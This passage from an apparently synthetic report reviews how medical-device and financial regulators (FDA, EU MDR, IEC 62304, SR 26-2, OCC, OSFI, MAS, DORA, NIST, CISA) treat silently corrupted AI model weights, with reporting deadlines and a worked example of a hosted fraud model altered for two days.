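| Remaining risk | Scans processed before the next hash, and damage that predates the reference hash |

The controls follow the standard's order of preference, which is safe design, then protective measures, then warnings. A vendor whose only control is a manual telling radiologists to use their own judgement relies on the weakest type.

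The probability combines Delta's error rate for a 51 MB model with an estimate that 1.32% of random bit flips do serious damage. That estimate comes from a classifier of everyday photographs, so a manufacturer should replace it with fault-injection results from its own model. The controls are still necessary when the probability is low, because the harm can continue for as long as the weight stays wrong.

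By the rule of three, the 300 detected flips show with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 1% of such flips. They don't show whether the check catches arithmetic errors, so a miscalculating processor needs a separate entry with known-case tests as its control.

An attack also needs its own entry, because manufacturers can't use error logs to predict how often someone will try one. Instead, they usually rate an attack by how easy it would be to carry out. If untrusted programs can run on a vulnerable card, the attack deserves a high rating even though nobody has reported one in a hospital.

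IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires more rigorous development for software that could cause more harm. Class A is for software that can't cause an unacceptable risk, class B for software that could cause minor injury, and class C for software that could cause serious injury or death. When classifying the software, the manufacturer assumes that it will fail but can consider controls outside the software.

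A vendor might argue that its product belongs in a lower risk class because a radiologist reads every scan. That argument is reasonable if the software only reorders a worklist, but much weaker if its score decides whether a second radiologist reads the scan. An assessor should therefore check that the hospital uses the software as the vendor's risk file describes.

### Whether any rule names altered weights

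IEC 62304 comes closest to covering hardware corruption explicitly. For class B and C software, manufacturers must consider whether a hazardous situation could result from a hardware failure that makes the software behave unpredictably. The standard predates modern AI and doesn't mention weights, but a bit flip in memory is a hardware failure of this kind.

| Text | Binding? | What it asks for after deployment | Does it reach weights in memory? |
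|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | A plan to monitor performance | Only through their effect on performance |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | No | Control of authorised updates | No |
| Section 524B | Yes | Finding and patching vulnerabilities | Attacks, in general terms |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Protection of code, data and execution | Yes, as "operational data" |
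| EU MDR | Yes | Control of single faults, monitoring | Yes, in general terms |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for devices from 2 August 2028 | Resilience to faults and attacks | Yes, in general terms |
| UK regulations of 2002 | Yes | Control of single faults, monitoring | Yes, in general terms |
| Good machine learning practice | No | Monitoring of deployed models | Only through their effect on performance |
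| ISO 14971 | Voluntary | Review of risks using data from the field | Yes, if the manufacturer identifies the hazard |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary | Analysis of problems and changes | Yes, as a hardware failure |

A law written in 2024 to require protection against particular attacks would have missed GPUHammer, while a general rule about single faults applies to any kind of memory. But general wording also lets the manufacturer decide which faults are foreseeable, and a reviewer may not think to question an omission. Before 2025, a manufacturer could fairly say that nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Given several published attacks and error logs from thousands of GPUs, a risk file that ignores altered weights would now be difficult to defend.

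### Reporting deadlines

If altered weights may have harmed a patient, the manufacturer usually has to tell the regulator within days or weeks. That period generally starts when the manufacturer learns of the event, so a hospital should inform the vendor as soon as it suspects a fault.

| Where and who | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to do so if it happened again | 30 calendar days |
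| US manufacturer | An event that needs remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| US manufacturer | Correcting or removing devices to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after starting |
| US hospital | Death (report to the FDA and the manufacturer) or serious injury (report to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |
| EU or British manufacturer | Serious incident | 15 days |
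| EU or British manufacturer | Death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health | 10 days |
| EU or British manufacturer | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |

These are deadlines, and European manufacturers must report as soon as they establish that the device may have caused the incident. They can send an incomplete first report and add the cause later. This matters for altered weights because finding the cause may require comparing memory contents or testing a suspect processor for weeks.

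A manufacturer doesn't automatically have to report a changed weight. If a hash check stops the machine before it scores any scans, nobody is harmed, but an American manufacturer must still consider whether the malfunction would be likely to cause serious injury if it happened again. A lost stroke alert that delays treatment by 11 minutes is borderline, while a fault that hides cancers from the second reader is much more likely to qualify. In the EU, indirect harm also counts, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting by arguing that a radiologist made the final decision.

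A vendor may also have to report the fix to the FDA. If it tells all its American customers to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC) because altered weights could endanger patients, it is probably correcting the device and has 10 working days to report this. Replacing the same graphics card at many hospitals wouldn't be exempt as routine servicing. The FDA usually doesn't require a report for patches to vulnerabilities whose risk is already controlled, because these patches aren't meant to reduce a risk to health.

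American hospitals may report malfunctions that caused no death or serious injury, but they don't have to. EU countries must encourage health professionals to report, and some, including Germany, require professional users to report suspected serious incidents. The AI Act also requires serious incidents to be reported, but for medical devices this covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, while harm to health is reported under the MDR.

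A useful report would include the date of the last successful hash check, the affected machine and card, the ECC setting, and whether anyone saved the altered weights. The forms don't cover all of this, and past reports to the FDA have often lacked even a date. Without these details, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator could connect similar faults at different hospitals.

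## What financial regulators ask for

Two sets of financial rules apply to an altered fraud model. Rules on model risk management cover how banks build, test and monitor their models. Rules on operational resilience cover the computer systems and data behind the models, and deal with integrity much more directly. None of the main texts mentions bit flips, so an assessor has to work out which general duties apply.

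### SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

For fifteen years, American supervisors judged banks' models by the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance divided validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design makes sense and the evidence supports it.
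- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the bank has implemented the model correctly and it still works as intended.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what happened, for example whether the payments it approved later led to disputes.

The agencies expected banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate purchased models as well as their own. Ongoing monitoring included "process verification", a check that every component of the model works as designed. Banks had to ensure that the model's code "cannot be altered except by approved parties" and that they could audit all changes.

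An examiner could reasonably have applied this to weights, which determine a model's output as much as its code does. But a change log records only what people do through the approved process, so a bank with perfect records could still have a model corrupted by a bit flip. The advice on sensitivity analysis was more useful. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended varying a model's parameter values, including to extremes, to see when its outputs become unstable, and fault injection is a severe version of this test.

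The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, keeps validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis but leaves much more to the bank:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Unauthorised changes to code | Banks should prevent them and log all changes | Not mentioned |
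| Focus of monitoring | Correct implementation and changing conditions | Changing conditions |
| AI | Not mentioned separately | Non-generative AI included, generative and agentic AI excluded |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank if poor management of its models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore has to show more than a departure from the guidance to criticize a bank that never checks its model weights.

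The new guidance covers most fraud models, because tree-based models and neural networks that only return a score are neither generative nor agentic. The agencies don't define those terms, so it is less clear how they would treat a transformer first trained to predict customers' next transactions. The guidance doesn't cover AI agents that decide whether to release held payments, or fixed rules with no statistical basis. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for these systems.

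The removal of the passage on code matters most for altered weights. The new description of monitoring lists changes in products, customers, data and markets as reasons a model might stop performing as expected. These all cause drift. A bank could follow the guidance closely, see its model's performance fall and retrain it without checking the weights.

More changes may follow. In the OCC bulletin that announced the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

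### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence". According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), this is the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework creates no new requirements, but Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations.

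The OCC's framework comes closer than the April guidance to describing silent corruption. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the risks the OCC highlights include vendor changes to models or data, and systems that keep running while taking inappropriate actions. The article advises banks to plan for incorrect operation as well as outages, and to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs. This is a lawyer's advice, not a rule, but a bank that followed it would be much better prepared for an altered weight.

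The OCC mentions fraud detection as one use, but the framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and the OCC leaves ordinary models to the April guidance. A bank with a gradient-boosted tree model therefore gets the less specific advice, even though a damaged leaf in that model can also keep causing wrong decisions without an outage.

American regulators want to know whether banks can track and audit AI agents' decisions and shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The FDIC is also reconsidering how it examines banks' technology. It has requested comments on incident response and threats from AI, among other subjects, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

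### Model rules in Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have kept or added expectations that the United States has relaxed. In Britain, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in May 2023, and the principles took effect on 17 May 2024. They cover all kinds of models, including AI models for fraud detection, at banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

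SS1/23 sets out five principles, which cover model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. The validation principle includes process verification, so British banks should confirm that all parts of a model work as intended. An assessor can ask how a bank confirms this for the weights in memory, but SS1/23 doesn't prescribe a method, so the bank might answer with a test from the day it installed the model.

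Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has finalized its new rules, *Guideline E-23*, which take effect on 1 May 2027. Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use* (2025) dates the final version to 11 September 2025. OSFI first proposed a twelve-month transition and institutions asked for three years, but the final guideline gives them nearly 20 months.

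The new guideline's definition of a model covers all methods that process input data to generate results, explicitly including AI and machine learning, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025). OSFI kept this broad definition despite requests to narrow it, so it may cover some of the fixed rules around a fraud model that the American guidance excludes. An older version remains in force until May 2027, and Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy, model risk management* reports that it applies only to deposit-taking institutions. A Canadian insurer's fraud model is therefore outside E-23 for now.

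The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The expectations on oversight and risk assessment apply from 7 October 2027. Those on controls such as testing, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management apply a year later. (The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) gives the second date as 8 October 2028, but Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms the 7th.)

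| | Applies from | Institutions | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Generative and agentic AI excluded |
| Britain | 17 May 2024 | Banks that use their own capital models | Covered like other models |
| Canada | 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Named explicitly |
| Singapore | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | All financial institutions | All forms |

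All four texts set supervisory expectations and leave the choice of checks to banks. None specifies how often a bank should check a model's weights.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding EU law and has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, payment firms, insurers and most other financial companies. Its rules are the same whether or not a system uses AI.

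Article 9 requires these companies to maintain high standards of "integrity and confidentiality of data, whether at rest, in use or in transit". Model weights are data at rest when stored on a disk and data in use when loaded into a GPU's memory, so a bank that verifies only the model file meets only part of this requirement. The article also requires systems that minimise the risk of data corruption, whether or not an attacker causes it, so a bank that runs its fraud model with ECC off should be able to explain why.

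Article 10 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalies and incidents, to set alert thresholds, and to test the mechanisms regularly. DORA doesn't define "promptly", but a monthly hash check of a model's weights would probably be too slow for a bank that processes a million payments a day. Article 12 requires companies to check the integrity of their data when they recover from an incident, which for a model means verifying the weights after reloading them.

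Companies must report major incidents to their supervisor. An incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. Those most relevant to an altered model are:

- The incident lasts more than 24 hours.
- An unauthorised change to data harms the company's business or its ability to comply with regulations.
- The incident affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients.
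- It costs the company more than €100,000.
- It attracts media coverage or repeated complaints.

A successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses is major without a second threshold, provided it affects critical services.

A bank that rents its model or servers remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. Its contract must cover data integrity and require the supplier to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also let the bank inspect and audit the supplier, and require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service.

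European supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A small firm that sells fraud scores to banks is unlikely to be on the list, though it may run its model on servers from a company that is. The bank then depends on its supplier's supplier for facts such as the ECC setting.

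### American rules on incidents and suppliers

The United States has no single equivalent of DORA. The closest binding reporting rule dates from 2021. It covers "computer-security incidents", whether accidents or attacks, and defines them as events that cause actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data.

A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, its operations, for example by affecting services to a material portion of its customers. A supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible if it determines that an incident has caused, or is likely to cause, a material disruption or degradation of its service lasting four hours or more. A supplier that doesn't check its weights may never make that determination.

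American guidance on suppliers is becoming less prescriptive. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) describes a proposal to replace the agencies' 2023 guidance, with comments due by 16 November 2026. The proposal would have banks match their checks on suppliers to the risk and let them accept some remaining risk where they can't practically reduce it. Non-compliance would not by itself lead to supervisory action. A bank that wants hash logs from its supplier needs to require them in the contract, because it can't count on regulation to make the supplier keep them.

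### The AI Act's exemption for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act (Annex III, point 5(b)) classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A model that only scores payments for fraud therefore doesn't have to meet Article 15's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

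The exemption depends on what the system is used for. If a bank also uses its fraud score to decide who gets a loan, the system may count as credit scoring. A fraud system that tries to detect emotions in customers' voices could be high-risk under another entry in the same annex. An assessor should therefore ask how the score is used after the payment decision.

DORA and EU payment rules apply whether or not the AI Act classes a model as high-risk. The payment rules require payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud. They also let firms skip an extra identity check on some low-risk payments while their fraud rates stay below set limits, so a bank could lose that permission if its model misses fraud for long enough. EU data protection law may also entitle a customer to human review if a purely automated decision has serious effects, such as a frozen account.

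Exempting fraud models from the AI Act's high-risk list matters less for integrity because DORA already covers data in use, and the high-risk duties would have taken effect nearly three years after DORA. But the exemption does remove the requirements for technical documentation and automatic logs, which would have given an assessor more evidence about a supplier's model.

### NIST and CISA on protecting weights

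Cybersecurity agencies have written about model weights more directly than financial regulators have, though their advice is voluntary. In its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that attacks may compromise "the confidentiality or integrity of training data, code, or model weights". The profile covers generative AI, but the weights of a non-generative fraud classifier need the same protection.

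In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems of all kinds. The general framework, revised in 2024, includes protecting the integrity of data in use and monitoring hardware, software and their running environments. Hashing weights in memory helps protect their integrity, and counting memory errors helps monitor the hardware. An assessor should check for a later version of the profile before quoting it in a contract.

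NIST's older catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific. Control SI-7 tells organisations to "employ integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" to software, firmware and information. An optional enhancement specifies checks at start-up, after certain events or at a set frequency. A bank could cite this control in a contract and specify that "information" includes the weights in GPU memory and that the checks run hourly.

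*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, as many banks do. It recommends using "digital signatures, and checksums to confirm each artifact's origin and integrity" and storing hashes of each model release securely. Its section on protecting weights deals mostly with theft.

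The joint guidance also recommends validating the system before and during use, and watching the model's architecture and settings for "unauthorized changes or unexpected modifications". It doesn't explain how to check weights in memory, so if a supplier says it follows the CISA guidance, an assessor should still ask which copy of the weights it hashes. In May 2025 several of the same agencies published *AI Data Security*, which recommends hashes and signatures for the data used to train and operate AI.

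### A hosted fraud model corrupted for two days

Suppose a supplier hosts the fraud model of the example bank, which processes a million payments a day. At 09:00 on Saturday, a weight changes in the memory of the supplier's server, and the model's sensitivity falls from 70% to 50%. The service stays up and every score is a valid number. At 09:00 on Monday, the supplier's weekly hash check detects the change, and the supplier phones the bank. By then, 400 extra frauds worth about $40,000 have gone through.

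If the bank is in the EU, DORA makes it responsible for detecting the fault. The supplier's duty to look for it comes mainly from its contract. Only the supplier can hash the weights, but the bank can send known cases through the same connection as its real payments. A test with fourteen suitable known frauds would almost certainly have revealed this fault on Saturday morning, so a supervisor might well ask why the bank didn't run one.

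The bank then has to decide whether the incident is major. Payments are a critical service, and the fault lasted 48 hours, which DORA counts from the start of the incident if the bank can establish when that was. The altered weight is also an unauthorised change to data, and it made the bank miss fraud. The duration and the data change each cross a threshold, although the bank could argue that $40,000 is too little to harm its business. If the bank is unsure, it can report the incident and later reclassify it as not major.

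Suppose the bank decides at 15:00 on Monday that the incident is major. The deadlines are then:

| Report | Rule | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after classification, and normally no later than 24 hours after the bank learns of the incident | Monday, 19:00 |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | Thursday, 19:00 |
| Final report, with the cause | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month later |
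| Notice to clients whose financial interests are affected | Without undue delay | As soon as the bank can identify them |

These times assume that the bank sends each report at its deadline. If an attacker altered the weight and could also read customers' data from GPU memory, the bank would generally also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under EU data protection law.

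An American bank with the same fault might not have to notify anyone, because missing 400 frauds among two million payments probably doesn't disrupt services to a material portion of its customers. Even the damaged leaf from the earlier example affects only 1.6% of payments. If the bank decided at 15:00 on Monday that the incident qualified, it would have 36 hours, until 03:00 on Wednesday, to report it. Canadian banks have 24 hours to report serious technology incidents to OSFI. Banks in Singapore have one hour to notify MAS of a severe incident and 14 days to explain its cause.

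A supervisor would want to know when the fault began, what caused it, which customers it affected and whether the bank has fixed it. Much of the evidence is in the supplier's hands:

| Question | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| When did it begin? | Times and results of past hash checks | Supplier |
| What changed? | Copy of the altered weights, reference hash | Supplier |
| Was it an accident? | Memory-error counts, ECC setting, list of programs on the machine | Supplier or its cloud provider |
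| Which payments were affected? | Inputs, scores and times | Bank |
| Which server scored them? | Server number for each score | Supplier, unless it sends the number with the score |
| Which decisions were wrong? | Results of rerunning the payments on a verified model | Bank and supplier together |
| Does the repair work? | Hash of the reloaded weights, known-case results | Supplier for the hash, bank for the test |
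| Who decided what, and when? | Incident log, messages to customers | Bank |

The bank can reconstruct some of the missing evidence. If the last successful hash check was a week earlier, the supplier can say only that the fault began sometime that week. But if the bank has stored its inputs and scores, it can rerun the old payments through the repaired service and find the first score that differs. This would date the fault to within seconds if an altered weight slightly changed nearly every score, but much less precisely if the damage were in a decision-tree leaf that few payments reach.

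The bank can't reconstruct the altered weights, so if the supplier restarts its server without saving them, the bank may be unable to give the cause in its final report. DORA's audit rights don't solve this, because an auditor can't inspect weights that the supplier never saved.

The contract should require the supplier to hash the weights in memory at a stated interval, report any mismatch within an hour, and save the altered weights before restarting. It should also specify the ECC configuration and require the supplier to include a server number with each score. The supplier should keep its logs for more than six months, because a fraud dispute can take that long. If the supplier rents its servers, it needs matching terms from the cloud provider.

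Some suppliers will refuse, and MAS addresses this most directly. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) reports that institutions should get sufficient assurance from their suppliers and use compensating controls where that assurance falls short. A bank using a hosted fraud model could run known cases through it throughout the day and compare a sample of its scores with those from the bank's own model. If the bank still can't bring the risk within its limits, MAS expects it to consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service.
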